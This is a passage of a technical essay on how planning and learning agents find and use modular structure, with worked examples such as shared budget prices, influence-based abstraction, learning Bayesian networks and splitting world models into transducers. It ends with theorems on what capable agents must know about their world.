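| Boiler off, greenhouse warm | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Boiler on, greenhouse cold | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Boiler on, greenhouse warm | 60 | 10 | 70 |

With a payment of 6, both plans would still have the boiler on in the long run, but the total for the first state would be 57 instead of 54. The greenhouse's planner can set the boiler's state freely in its own calculations, so at a payment of 6, but not at 9, it would gain by assuming that the boiler is already on.

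Guestrin and Gordon prove that the messages always converge in a finite number of rounds to a solution of the linear program that a central planner would solve. This may not be the best plan, because the value function is still a sum of local functions. Like exact inference, the method needs small subsystems and small interfaces. If several subsystems are identical, such as the cylinders of an engine, plans and messages computed for one can be reused for the others.

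How much computation a division saves depends on whether the parts are active at the same time. One robot moving through ten rooms with 100 positions each has 1,000 possible positions, while ten robots with 100 positions each have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible combinations of positions. Guestrin and Gordon call the first kind of division serial and the second parallel, and their method can handle both.

### A price for a shared budget

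Sometimes the parts share only a limited resource, as when ten robots draw on one supply of fuel. An agent can then put a penalty on each unit of the resource and plan for each part separately, subtracting the penalty for what that part uses from its reward. Guestrin and Gordon mention an earlier planner designed for this case, by Meuleau and colleagues, which could not handle shared variables or goals that need several parts to succeed together.

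Suppose three rooms share three portable heaters. A room's first and second heaters are worth 10 and 4 in room A, 8 and 5 in room B, and 6 and 1 in room C. Each room's controller takes every heater that is worth more to that room than its price.

| Price per unit | Units taken by A, B and C | Total | Limit on the worth of any split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 27 |
| 4.5 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 24.5 |
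| 5.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 24 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 25 |

The agent raises the price if the controllers take too many units and lowers it if they take too few. At any price between 5 and 6, they take exactly three in total. Each room then gets one unit, and the total worth is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24.

The limit in the last column shows that no other split is better. At a price λ, it is the cost of the whole budget plus the largest profit that each room could make:

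λ × budget + Σ (largest value of worth − λ × units)

The value of a split is the cost of its units plus the rooms' profits. The units in any split within the budget cost at most λ × budget, so its value can't exceed λ × budget plus the sum of the rooms' largest profits. At a price of 5.5, this limit is 16.5 + 4.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 24. Giving each room one unit reaches the limit, so it is the best split.

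The agent never has to consider combinations of rooms. With 100 rooms that could each take between 0 and 10 units, there are 11¹⁰⁰ combinations before the budget rules any out, but the agent needs only 1,100 calculations for each price it tries. The same method works when each part is a decision process of its own, with a price on the fuel it uses. If each day has its own budget, it also needs its own price.

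### When no price works

For a single resource, some price leads to the best split (apart from ties) if each extra unit in a room is worth no more than the one before. There may be no such price if a room needs several units at once. Suppose there are only two units. Room D gains 14 from two units but nothing from one, and room E gains 8 from one unit and nothing more from a second. The best plan gives both units to D, for a total gain of 14.

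No price leads to this plan. D's controller will pay up to 7 per unit, and E's will pay up to 8. Below 7, both want to buy, and together they want three units when only two are available. Between 7 and 8, only E's controller buys, so one unit goes unused and the total worth is 8. Above 8, neither buys.

The limit on any split is lowest at a price of 7, where it is 14 + 0 + 1 = 15. The difference of 1 between this limit and the true best of 14 is called the duality gap. An agent that finds the plan worth 14 by some other method can tell from the limit that the plan is at most 1 short of the best, but it can't tell from the price alone that the plan is optimal.

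The gap would vanish if the budget had to hold only on average. The agent could alternate daily between heating both rooms with three units, which is worth 22, and heating only E with one unit, which is worth 8. This would use two units a day on average and be worth 15 a day. It would work if the budget were a monthly fuel allowance, but not if the two units were the only heaters in the building.

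The gap also matters less when many parts share a large budget. With 101 rooms like D, 101 like E and 202 units, the limit at a price of 7 is 1,515. The best plan heats 51 of the D rooms and 100 of the E rooms, and is worth 1,514 in total. The gap is still 1, but that is less than 0.1% of the total. The price alone still doesn't produce the plan, because every D controller is indifferent at 7 and someone has to choose which 51 D rooms get heat. In a small system, the agent can instead plan for D and E together, just as it can put strongly connected variables in one cluster.

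### Replacing the rest of the world with a prediction

A part may also depend on what happens outside it in ways that a payment or a price doesn't cover. A waiter needs to know when the food will be ready, but not how the cook prepares it. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, turn this idea into an exact method called influence-based abstraction. It replaces everything outside an agent's local problem with a prediction of its effect on that problem:

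1. **Choose the local variables.** They must include every variable that directly affects the agent's rewards or observations.
2. **Find the sources of influence.** These are the outside variables, and the actions of other agents, with an arrow into a local variable.
3. **Predict the sources.** For each time step, work out the probability I(u | D) of each combination u of their values. D is whatever part of the local history is relevant to the prediction.
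4. **Average over the prediction.** The new table for a local variable z is P(z′ | x, a, D) = Σᵤ P(z′ | x, a, u) × I(u | D), where x is the present local state and a is the agent's action.

The agent can then plan with the local variables and D alone. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy in this smaller model is also the best in the full one, given what the other agents do. Without the method, the agent would have to reason about everything the others might have seen and done. Another agent with two actions and two possible observations at each step has about a million possible histories after ten steps.

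In one example, a rover drives across Mars while a satellite decides whether to compute a route for it. The satellite has a battery and may have other rovers to help. The rover only needs to know the chance that a route will arrive at the next step, not these details. This chance can depend on how long the rover has waited, since a long wait may mean the satellite's battery is low. But once a route arrives, it stays available, so the rover only has to remember whether and when it arrived. After ten steps, the rover has to distinguish 11 possibilities instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

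The prediction may need the agent's entire local history. This happens when the outside world's past affects its future and local events give evidence about that past. Suppose a flat gets some of its heat through the wall from the flat next door. If the neighbour tosses a coin every evening to decide whether to stay in, past temperatures don't help with the prediction. If the neighbour may be away for the whole month, and otherwise stays in on random evenings, the agent only needs to remember whether any evening this month has been warm. If the neighbour works shifts on an unknown rota, the order of the warm and cold evenings matters too.

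In a second example from Oliehoek and colleagues, two robots search a house for a lost object. To predict where the first robot is, the second needs the history of its own position, the object's position, and whether either robot has found the object. Whether the object has been found is easy to store, because once found, it stays found. If the object also stays in one place, its history is a single location. But if it could be in any of ten rooms at each of ten steps, it has up to 10¹⁰ possible histories. An algorithm can find a smallest set of variables to remember, but Oliehoek and colleagues expect that a person will usually have to find a way to summarise the history of those variables.

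If one outside source affects several local variables, predicting each variable separately has the same flaw as tracking the hospital's two generators separately. Separate predictions are exact if each variable has its own source and those sources are independent given D.

Oliehoek and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't always save computation, because computing the prediction can be as hard as any other inference problem. The method is most useful when the prediction is easy to compute, or when the agent has to plan many times in the same surroundings. The prediction also assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed, so the rover needs a new prediction if the satellite changes its policy. But a planner that controls both the rover and the satellite can treat as equivalent all satellite policies that give the same chances of a route, and search through those chances instead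 of through every policy.

### When distant parts stop mattering

An agent with many neighbours would benefit from ignoring everything beyond a certain distance. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies when this is safe in systems such as traffic and wireless networks. Each agent has its own state and reward, and its next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its neighbours. The goal is to maximise the agents' total discounted reward, with each agent acting only on local information.

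The important condition is exponential decay. Take two situations that are identical up to k links away from an agent but may differ in any way beyond that. The condition requires that the agent's own expected reward in the two situations differ by at most

c × ρᵏ⁺¹

for some constant c and some ρ below 1. The agent can then estimate its long-term reward from its surroundings up to k links away. Qu, Wierman and Li use such estimates to improve all the local policies together, with computation that depends on the size of the largest such neighbourhood instead of the whole network. They prove that this comes close to a point where small changes to the policies no longer help, which is not necessarily the best set of local policies.

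*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) repeats an earlier proof that two assumptions guarantee exponential decay. Each agent's policy must depend only on its own state and those of its neighbours, and each reward must lie between 0 and a maximum r. Then ρ is at most the discount factor γ, and c is r/(1 − γ). This holds because effects travel one link per step. A difference more than k links away can't reach the agent for k + 1 steps, and from then on discounting multiplies every reward by at most γᵏ⁺¹.

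This guarantee holds however strong the links are, but it is often too weak to be useful. To keep the error below 1 per cent of the largest possible value, the agent needs the following surroundings in a row of rooms that are each warm or cold:

| Discount factor | Links to look in each direction | Rooms to include | Combinations of their states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 8,192 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | about 10²⁶ |
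| 0.99 | 458 | 917 | about 10²⁷⁶ |

In a square grid, an agent that looks only six links away must still consider 85 rooms. Discounting alone therefore doesn't make the problem small enough for an agent that cares about the distant future.

Weak interaction can help here. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves that if interactions between agents are below a certain limit, the effect of a change in one agent's state on other agents' states shrinks exponentially with distance. This decay can be faster than discounting alone would make it, and it also occurs when agents care about their average reward over all time, with no discounting. If ρ were 0.5, for example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would need to look only about as far as the first row of the table suggests, depending on c. The paper also reports exponential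 decay in many randomly generated networks, though these may not resemble real ones.

The assumption of local policies excludes many shared resources. Suppose 1,000 machines stand in a row, and one technician always repairs the broken machine nearest the left end. If the first and last machines are both broken, the last waits an extra step, although 998 machines stand between them. Making the row longer doesn't weaken this effect. If owners can instead hire any number of technicians at a fixed price, each owner can use the states of their machine and its neighbours to decide whether to hire one, and the guarantee applies again.

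## Finding the modules

Belief propagation, cluster tracking and factored planning all start from a list of variables and the links between them. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to discover both. It has to choose the variables first, because a bad choice can hide the modules.

### The same world in different variables

Suppose two quantities, x and y, have no effect on each other. At each step, x shrinks to 0.9 of its value and y to 0.5 of its value. An agent that records their sum s = x + y and their difference d = x − y will find these rules instead:

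- s′ = 0.7s + 0.2d
- d′ = 0.2s + 0.7d

Each new value depends on both old ones, so the interaction graph has links between s and d, although the world is the same. The agent can recover the modules by looking for combinations of s and d that shrink by a fixed factor at each step. Here s′ + d′ = 0.9(s + d) and s′ − d′ = 0.5(s − d), so the combinations are x and y, apart from a factor of two.

Wentworth's *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* retells a story by the design writer Don Norman about his refrigerator. It had controls labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator", but each changed the temperature of both compartments. One control set the machine's only thermostat, and the other divided the cold air from its only cooling mechanism between the compartments. Suppose the machine produces 10 units of cooling and sends 60 per cent to the freezer, so the compartments get 6 and 4. To give only the freezer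 one more unit, the owner has to raise the total to 11 and the freezer's share to about 64 per cent. The controls independently adjust the total cooling and the freezer's share, but an owner who thinks in terms of compartments has to adjust both to change one temperature.

Wentworth also describes a designer and an engineer who argued for half an hour about putting something at the top of a web page. The designer's tools built pages from the bottom up, so nothing else had to move, but the engineer's tools built them from the top down, so adding something at the top meant moving everything else on the page.

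For a system like Simon's row of rooms, an agent can always find variables that don't affect each other. If the three rooms have average temperatures a, b and c, these variables are the difference a − c, which fades at a rate of 2; the difference between b and the mean of a and c, which fades at a rate of 8; and the average over the whole building, which stays constant. However, a heater in room A changes all three variables, and a thermometer in room A measures a mixture of them. An agent that acts through heaters and observes through thermometers may be better off using the room temperatures as its variables, even though they affect each other. An agent's variables have to suit its sensors, actions and rewards as well as the way the world changes.

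### Learning the links from data

Once an agent has chosen its variables, it can learn a Bayesian network from observations in two main ways. One is to test for independence. For example, if the agent finds that the temperatures of rooms 1 and 3 are independent given the temperature of room 2, it concludes that rooms 1 and 3 have no direct link. Such tests can sometimes show which way an arrow points, because a collider produces a different pattern of independences from a chain or a fork, but they can't distinguish a chain from the same chain with its arrows reversed.

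With thirty variables, there are 435 pairs to test. Two variables without a direct link might become independent only when the agent holds a particular set of the other 28 constant, and there are 268 million such sets. If no variable has more than three parents, the agent needs to try only sets of up to three. That leaves 3,683 sets for each pair, or about 1.6 million tests in all.

The other way is to score each possible network on its fit to the data, with a penalty for each number in its tables. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion, is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the data, minus ½ ln N for each number in the tables, where N is the number of observations. Suppose two rooms are each warm half the time and match on 60 per cent of occasions. A link between them raises the log probability by 0.02 per observation and requires one extra number. With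 100 observations, the link raises the log probability by 2.0 and the penalty by 2.3, so the agent leaves it out. With 200, the increases are 4.0 and 2.6, so the agent includes it. An agent with little data will therefore miss weak links, which are also the safest to ignore.

Scoring one network is easy, but there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible networks for just ten variables. Chickering's *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any network with a limited number of parents per variable scores above a given level on a standard Bayesian measure. The proof used a complicated prior and a dataset with only one record, so it left open whether learning gets easier with plenty of data.

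*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) shows that finding the network with the fewest parameters that represents a distribution exactly is NP-hard, even when the learner has access to the true distribution. This rules out an efficient method for the general case unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard if the learner can instantly find out whether any two variables are independent given any others, or if it considers only networks with at most k parents per variable, for any k of three or more. The proof takes a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether removing a given number of arrows from a graph can break every cycle, and converts it into a learning problem.

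The distributions in this proof contain hidden variables, so no network of the observed variables matches their independences exactly. Chickering and colleagues describe two easier cases:

- **A perfect match with few parents.** If some network of the observed variables implies exactly the independences that hold, and the agent knows a fixed limit on the number of parents, the number of tests it needs grows only polynomially with the number of variables.
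- **A known order.** If the agent knows an order of the variables that fits the best network, it can find each variable's parents by adding them one at a time and then removing any it doesn't need. The independences must still match some network perfectly, but this network may include hidden variables.

The researchers think these assumptions are unlikely to hold in most real situations. But an agent that watches its world over time has an advantage over one with unordered records, because causes come before their effects. If its time steps are short enough, it knows their order without having to work it out.

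The requirement of a perfect match can fail in very simple systems. For example, the staircase lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp. An independence test on the lamp and either switch therefore finds no link. A search that adds one arrow at a time stops with no arrows, because neither arrow alone improves the fit. An agent that can act will discover both links quickly, because flipping either switch always changes the lamp.

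A simpler kind of structure can be harder to find. Chickering and colleagues also report that finding the highest-scoring tree is fast, but that Meek proved it is hard to find the highest-scoring row, a tree in which no variable has more than two neighbours.

### Grouping variables into clusters

The Boyen–Koller algorithm keeps separate beliefs about clusters of variables, so an agent that has learned a dynamic Bayesian network must still choose the clusters before using it. Thirty variables can be grouped in about 8 × 10²³ ways. Frogner and Pfeffer, in *Discovering Weakly-Interacting Factors in a Complex Stochastic Process*, looked for a quick way to predict which groupings would produce small errors.

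Their best predictor was the mutual information between variables after one time step. The agent assumes that all its variables are independent and every value is equally likely, projects this belief one step forward, and measures how strongly each pair has become correlated. For the row of three rooms with a draught, this gives 0.0072 for rooms 1 and 2, 0.0032 for rooms 2 and 3, and zero for rooms 1 and 3. If a cluster can hold only two rooms, the agent should put rooms 1 and 2 together, because this cuts only the weaker link, between rooms 2 and 3.

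Frogner and Pfeffer compared ten such scores on 400 random networks with 12 variables and 50 with 20 variables. They made the larger networks more realistic by including some deterministic variables and some links that matter only in certain contexts. The table gives the average error in the joint belief for six of the scores, as a multiple of the error for the best one:

| Score for a pair of variables | 12 variables | 20 variables |
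|---|---|---|
| Mutual information after one step | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information between one step and the next | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Number of variables that both affect | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Number of direct links between them | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Largest number of links into a cluster | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Separability of the pair's joint table | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The fifth score, which applies to whole clusters, comes from Boyen and Koller's bound on old errors. Counting links works poorly because it treats strong and weak links alike. Separability has a good theory behind it but did badly, probably because it is a property of a whole cluster's table and means little for a pair.

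The researchers then tried the best score on the freeway and water networks, which Boyen and Koller had divided by hand. When clusters could have up to five variables, a search that moved and swapped variables found the same two clusters of five for the freeway as Boyen and Koller had. With a limit of four, it grouped the car's sideways action with its sideways speed and lane position, whereas Boyen and Koller had grouped the action with whether the lanes on either side were clear. The automatic grouping had about a fourteenth of the manual grouping's error. On the water network, it had about a fortieth. Some of that improvement came from keeping larger tables, because the automatic grouping used two clusters of four and the manual grouping used clusters of two, four and two.

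Faster searches didn't always find good groupings. A method that only cut the weakest links between pairs took 12 seconds on the freeway network, compared with 300 seconds for the more thorough search, but its error was 2.6 times that of the manual grouping. All these results come from networks small enough to track exactly, and the agent must know the network to compute any of the scores.

### Splitting a world model into transducers

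Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, start with a single large world model and look for conditions under which it splits into smaller ones. They describe world models as transducers. A transducer receives an input x at each step, such as an action, and produces an output y, such as an observation. It also has a hidden memory r, which changes to r′. Its rule is the probability

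T(y, r′ | x, r)

of each output and next memory, given the input and present memory. Boyd and colleagues use "interface" for an input-output process, meaning the probabilities of every output sequence given every input sequence. They prove that a transducer can produce such a process exactly when past outputs don't depend on future inputs.

Two transducers can form a larger one. Suppose T has memory r, and a second transducer U, with memory s, receives both the input and the output of T. The probability for the combined system is the product of the two:

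V(y, z, r′, s′ | x, r, s) = T(y, r′ | x, r) × U(z, s′ | x, y, s)

For a fixed input and fixed outputs, the agent can write each transducer as a matrix, with a column for every present memory and a row for every next one. The matrix for V is the Kronecker product of the other two matrices. This product replaces each entry of the first matrix with a copy of the second matrix multiplied by that entry.

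The paper's grid world is a simple example. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid and stays where it is if it runs into the edge. One transducer tracks its column and another its row. A third receives both positions and produces the reward. Leaving the outputs aside, these are the matrices for the action "right" on a three-by-three grid:

```
column        row

0 0 0         1 0 0
1 0 0         0 1 0
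0 1 1         0 0 1
```

The first matrix moves the agent one column to the right, unless the agent is already in the last column. The second keeps the row the same. Their Kronecker product is a nine-by-nine matrix that gives the next square for each of the nine squares. The two small matrices have 18 entries in total, and the large one has 81. On a 100-by-100 grid, the two small matrices would have 20,000 entries in total, and the large one would have 100 million.

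Splitting the model into modules lets the agent update its beliefs about each module from that module's inputs and outputs alone. After moving right, for example, the agent revises its belief about the column and leaves its belief about the row unchanged. It can learn the modules separately or in parallel. Boyd and colleagues also prove that if each module uses the least memory needed to predict its outputs as well as possible, so does the combined model.

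This works only if the agent observes the signals that pass between modules. Suppose an agent on the three-by-three grid can't see its position and thinks all nine squares are equally likely. The only reward is in the bottom right corner, and the agent receives none, so it can rule that square out. Of the eight squares left, two are in the right-hand column and two are in the bottom row. If the agent keeps separate beliefs about its column and its row, it will give a probability of 1/4 to being in the right-hand column and 1/4 to being in the bottom row. Together these imply a probability of 1/16 for the corner, when it should be zero.

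### Two tests for a split

To decompose a model, an agent needs to know whether one group of variables could drive another. Boyd and colleagues give two tests. If the agent knows the hidden variables, it can calculate the intransducibility of a proposed split with inputs X, outputs Y and memory R. This is the sum over all times t of

I[ later memory and outputs ; earlier inputs, outputs and memory | present memory and later inputs ]

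where I is mutual information and the bar again means "given". It measures how much the past reveals about the future beyond what the present memory and later inputs already reveal. It is zero exactly when X can drive Y through R, since the memory must then contain everything from the past that matters.

If the agent has only observations, it can calculate the acausality, which is the sum over all times t of

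I[ earlier outputs ; later inputs | earlier inputs ]

Suppose a coin toss sets a switch at every step, and a lamp copies the switch one step later. If the agent treats the switch as the input, the acausality is zero, because the lamp's past gives no information about future tosses. If it treats the lamp as the input, the acausality is one bit per step, because the switch's latest position reveals what the lamp will do next. The agent concludes that the switch can drive the lamp and not the other way round. But if the lamp copied the switch within the same step, the acausality would be zero in both directions, and the test would not show which one controls the other.

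The algorithm looks for the smallest group of outputs that all the remaining variables could drive, splits it off as a module, and repeats this on what is left. Boyd and colleagues work through an imaginary Mars rover:

1. The camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation splits off first.
2. Neither the battery nor the internal temperature can split off alone. The heater needs power, and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. Together they form one module.
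3. Sunlight and outside temperature depend on the weather and not on any command, so the weather is a module too. Only the commands to the motors and heater remain.

The rover can then ignore modules it doesn't need. To reach a destination on a sunny day, it can plan with the navigation module alone. At night, when it stands still and has to keep warm, it needs the weather module and the combined power and temperature module.

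The method covers only feedforward networks, in which no output affects an earlier module. This is a serious restriction because agents usually face feedback. A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold, so past temperatures help to predict future heating, and the acausality from heater to room is above zero even though the heater warms the room. In the paper, the rover has the same problem at night, because its heating decisions depend on past battery voltages.

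Boyd and colleagues also acknowledge that both tests need probabilities over long histories, which can be infeasible to compute, and they report no experiments. Searching for the smallest group adds more computation. With thirty observed signals, there are about a billion groups to consider, or 4,525 if the agent knows that some module has at most three signals. The method also takes its variables as given. If x and y each have some random noise, an agent that observes only their sum and difference will find that the sum helps to predict the difference and vice versa, so the algorithm will leave the two as one module.

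### Are good splits scarce?

In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth argues that interfaces are scarce. He defines an interface as anything that translates between two structures, such as a refrigerator's controls or a tax accountant. He points out that people pay lawyers, accountants and programmers a great deal to translate what they want into the terms of a complicated system. In an online comment about why large organisations fail, he applied this to dividing up problems, writing that good new divisions are hard to find and that anyone who could find them reliably would make a lot of money.

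The high pay of accountants is rather indirect evidence for this, since accountants help people use a system that already exists. Wentworth's comparison of markets is more direct. A buyer can order petrol by type and quantity, and anyone can check the delivery, but someone who hires an expert often can't tell good work from bad. The expert's part of the job is then like a dial that doesn't click, because the buyer gets no separate sign that it is right.

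One commenter disagreed with Wentworth, arguing that groups plainly achieve things that individuals can't, and that much of this comes from giving people different parts of a job. The commenter cited a roughly linear relationship between the value of start-up companies and their number of employees. This is weak evidence, because a valuable company can afford to hire more people. But science, engineering and manufacturing all rely on dividing work, and Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets are good divisions. His claim is about problems in general. A plan that divides a problem repeatedly needs every division to work. If it needs fifty divisions, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 8 per cent.

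The two views make different predictions about unfamiliar problems. If good divisions are scarce, a team's first division of a new problem should usually be poor, adding people should help little at first, and a good division should spread quickly once found. If good divisions are common, new teams should soon gain nearly in proportion to their size. Established firms don't help distinguish the views, because both predict that these firms work well. Even if good divisions are scarce, established firms may be using ones that took generations to find, and firms with bad ones may have closed.

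Good splits can be rare but easy to find, which resolves part of the disagreement. There are 77,558,760 ways to divide a row of thirty rooms into two groups of fifteen. Only one of them cuts a single link, and the average division cuts fifteen, so good splits are extremely rare even in a very modular world. But an agent that knows which rooms are neighbours can find the best split by counting fifteen rooms from one end, whereas an agent that can only try whole divisions may need millions of attempts. Wentworth's position is strongest for problems where nobody yet knows the links, or even the right variables.

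The more computation a split saves, the longer it is worth searching for. In the earlier example, dividing a 20-action goal into four subgoals cut the search from about 3.5 billion sequences to 972. If testing a wrong division also takes 972 sequences, the agent can test more than three million of them and still search fewer sequences in total than it would without a split, even if it plans only once. When the saving is smaller, the agent has to use the split many times. For the freeway network, Boyen and Koller's two clusters saved 1.6 seconds per update, so it would take about 190 updates to make up for a 300-second search. Frogner and Pfeffer probably had a faster computer, on which each update would save less time, so the real number is likely to be higher. Other agents in the same surroundings can also copy the split without repeating the search.

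A wrong split wastes the time spent looking for it, and it can also lead to worse solutions. One participant in *How to partition teams to move fast?*, a debate about dividing up work, argued that relying on a supposed separation between tasks often does more harm than good. In a team that designs a laser instrument, for example, the best solution to a problem with the laser may be to change the software. If the laser group and the software group each assume the other's design is fixed, neither will find that solution.

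## Evidence that limited agents learn and use modules

Living things are modular at many scales, even though dividing a system into good modules takes effort and no designer does it for them. For example, changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs, and many proteins have parts that still work when biologists attach them to other proteins.

### Goals that change in a modular way

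Simulated evolution usually produces non-modular designs. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon investigated why by evolving logic circuits in a computer. The circuits became highly non-modular when they had to compute the same function throughout, but modular when the goal switched every 20 generations between functions made of the same subproblems.

One such function might test whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and the next whether X differs from Y *or* Z differs from W. Both make the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results, so a circuit with a separate part for each comparison can adapt by changing only the last step.

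In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues followed this up with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They note that goals of this kind can also make evolution much faster. An even simpler example shows how both effects can arise. A creature senses food as a signal x and air as a signal y, and its stomach responds with strength ax + by. The right strength is always x, so the stomach should respond to food alone, with a = 1 and b = 0.

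If x and y are always both 1, any a and b that add up to 1 will do. That includes a = b = 0.5, which needlessly ties the stomach to the air supply. If this environment alternates with one where x is 1 and y is −1, which requires a − b = 1, the only pair that works in both is a = 1 and b = 0. For a creature that starts with a = b = 0.5, moving to this pair is also the smallest change that suits the second environment. It then needs no further change, however often the environments alternate.

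Variation produces modules only if it is itself modular. If the right response in the second environment were 0 instead of 1, only a = b = 0.5 would work in both environments.

These results show that modular variation can produce modules, but they do not show that it produced the ones in nature. The 2009 model comes from the same group, so it helps to explain the effect but does not independently confirm it. Bacteria in changing environments usually have more modular metabolic networks than those in stable ones, which is some evidence that the effect occurs in nature. But the effect requires goals that keep changing often, and many modular traits face steady demands. For example, a fruit fly needs the same body segments in every generation, yet the genes that lay them out form a robust module.

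Another proposed cause is a penalty on connections, which tends to remove the links a network doesn't need, even if its goal never changes. On its own, though, a penalty can make a network sparse without giving it the right links. In the first environment, it would rule out a = b = 0.5 but would not favour a stomach that responds only to food over one that responds only to air.

### A conjecture about mirrored structure

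Wentworth conjectured that evolution in a modular world tends to produce agents whose world models have the same structure as the world. He means a world where distant objects affect each other only through short summaries. For example, the motion of the planets depends on the sun's mass and position, but not on the currents of plasma inside it. The agents' models may be implicit, so nothing in an agent has to look like a map. Wentworth expected that somebody could turn the idea into a theorem, but he gave no proof.

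Besides the evolved circuits, Wentworth cited the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. On the usual reading, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem proves much less, a criticism they credit to Wentworth himself. Under strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. An agent can have a deterministic policy without modelling anything, as a heater stuck at one setting does.

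Organisms may instead be modular because modular bodies are easier for evolution to alter, whatever their environment is like. To support the conjecture over this explanation, an experiment would have to show that the boundaries between an organism's modules match boundaries in its environment.

### What competence reveals about an agent's model

The conjecture is that a successful agent needs a world model and that the model's structure matches the world's. Richens and colleagues prove a version of the first part. They assume a world with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy.

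A goal in their theorem is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who knows the agent's policy can work out the probability P of each transition from one state to another under each action, with an error of at most

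√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method makes the agent choose between incompatible goals. To estimate the probability that a push opens a door, an investigator could let the agent choose between stepping left first and then having the door open on at most k of ten pushes, and stepping right first and then having it open on more than k. If the true probability is 0.7, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the best agent steps right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The value of k at which it switches gives a rough estimate of the probability that a push opens the door, and using more pushes makes the estimate more precise.

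With a depth of 101 and a failure rate δ of 10 per cent, the estimate for the door is off by at most 0.07. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be competent in this sense and know almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal even if its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

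The method was tested in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it shrank in proportion to about 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to achieve. This suggests that the theorem's assumption of competence at every goal is stronger than necessary, at least in very small worlds.

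### Why the model need not be modular

The theorem's method recovers a table of transition probabilities. For the thirty rooms, an agent that stores thirty short rules could behave identically to one that stores the whole table. The method would then recover the same model from both, and no theorem based only on behaviour could distinguish them.

The table can even leave out how the world's variables affect each other. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. Almost any such table also fits a world where Y affects X instead. An agent can therefore be optimal at every goal without knowing which variable affects the other, although it would need to know this to adapt when somebody changes one of the mechanisms.

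A limit on memory brings the result closer to Wentworth's conjecture. If an agent's whole policy fits into a megabyte, and the policy determines the table to some accuracy, then a megabyte is enough to describe the table that accurately. A small agent can therefore be generally competent only in a world with a short description. That world need not be sparse, because the densely connected model magnet also has a short description. The argument also does not show how the agent organizes the information in its memory.

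*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes several of the assumptions. The agent may see only part of the state and choose at random, and it has to do well only on average. Its task is to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose the bets fall into separate groups, such as bets about heating and bets about lighting. Within each group, the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for opposite, confident bets, or the agent will lose too many bets. Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity".

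This is weaker than its name suggests. An agent could store one bit for whether the heating is on and another for whether the heating and the light match. It could then answer every question about the heating or the light, but no part of its memory would represent the light alone, and both bits would have to change whenever the heating went off. Nayebi also proves that two agents with almost no avoidable losses on the same bets, and no unnecessary distinctions in memory, must have the same memory states up to relabelling. But relabelling can turn a modular memory into a tangled one. His prediction that capable AI systems will develop "modular specialization" therefore goes beyond what these theorems establish.

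### Reliable in some places only

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can stay competent at every goal as goals get deeper, if its policy is deterministic and depends only on the goal and the present state. For any failure rate below 100 per cent, there is some goal on which the agent's failure rate will be higher. For example, an agent that performs a step 99 per cent as well as possible will do less than half as well as possible on a goal that needs that step 69 times in a row.

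The proof relies on unlimited depth, not on complexity, and applies equally to very small worlds, although Lu and colleagues present the result as a fact about large, complex worlds. The result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes the depth in advance.

Instead of asking for reliability everywhere, Lu and colleagues certify one transition at a time. To test an agent's knowledge of the door, they would make it choose between having the door open exactly r times in n pushes and exactly r + 1 times. With a true probability of 0.7 and 100 pushes, the best agent first prefers the smaller number at r = 70. The estimate is then 70.5/101, or 0.698. If the true probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply, the transition passes, and the error is at most

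1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Except for the part due to the agent's failures, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The earlier limit shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. In the experiments with a depth of 100, the new limit was 0.67 percentage points and the old one was 5.31. However, the test needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, from a simulator or records, so it can check what an agent knows about a familiar world but can't discover the rules of an unfamiliar one.

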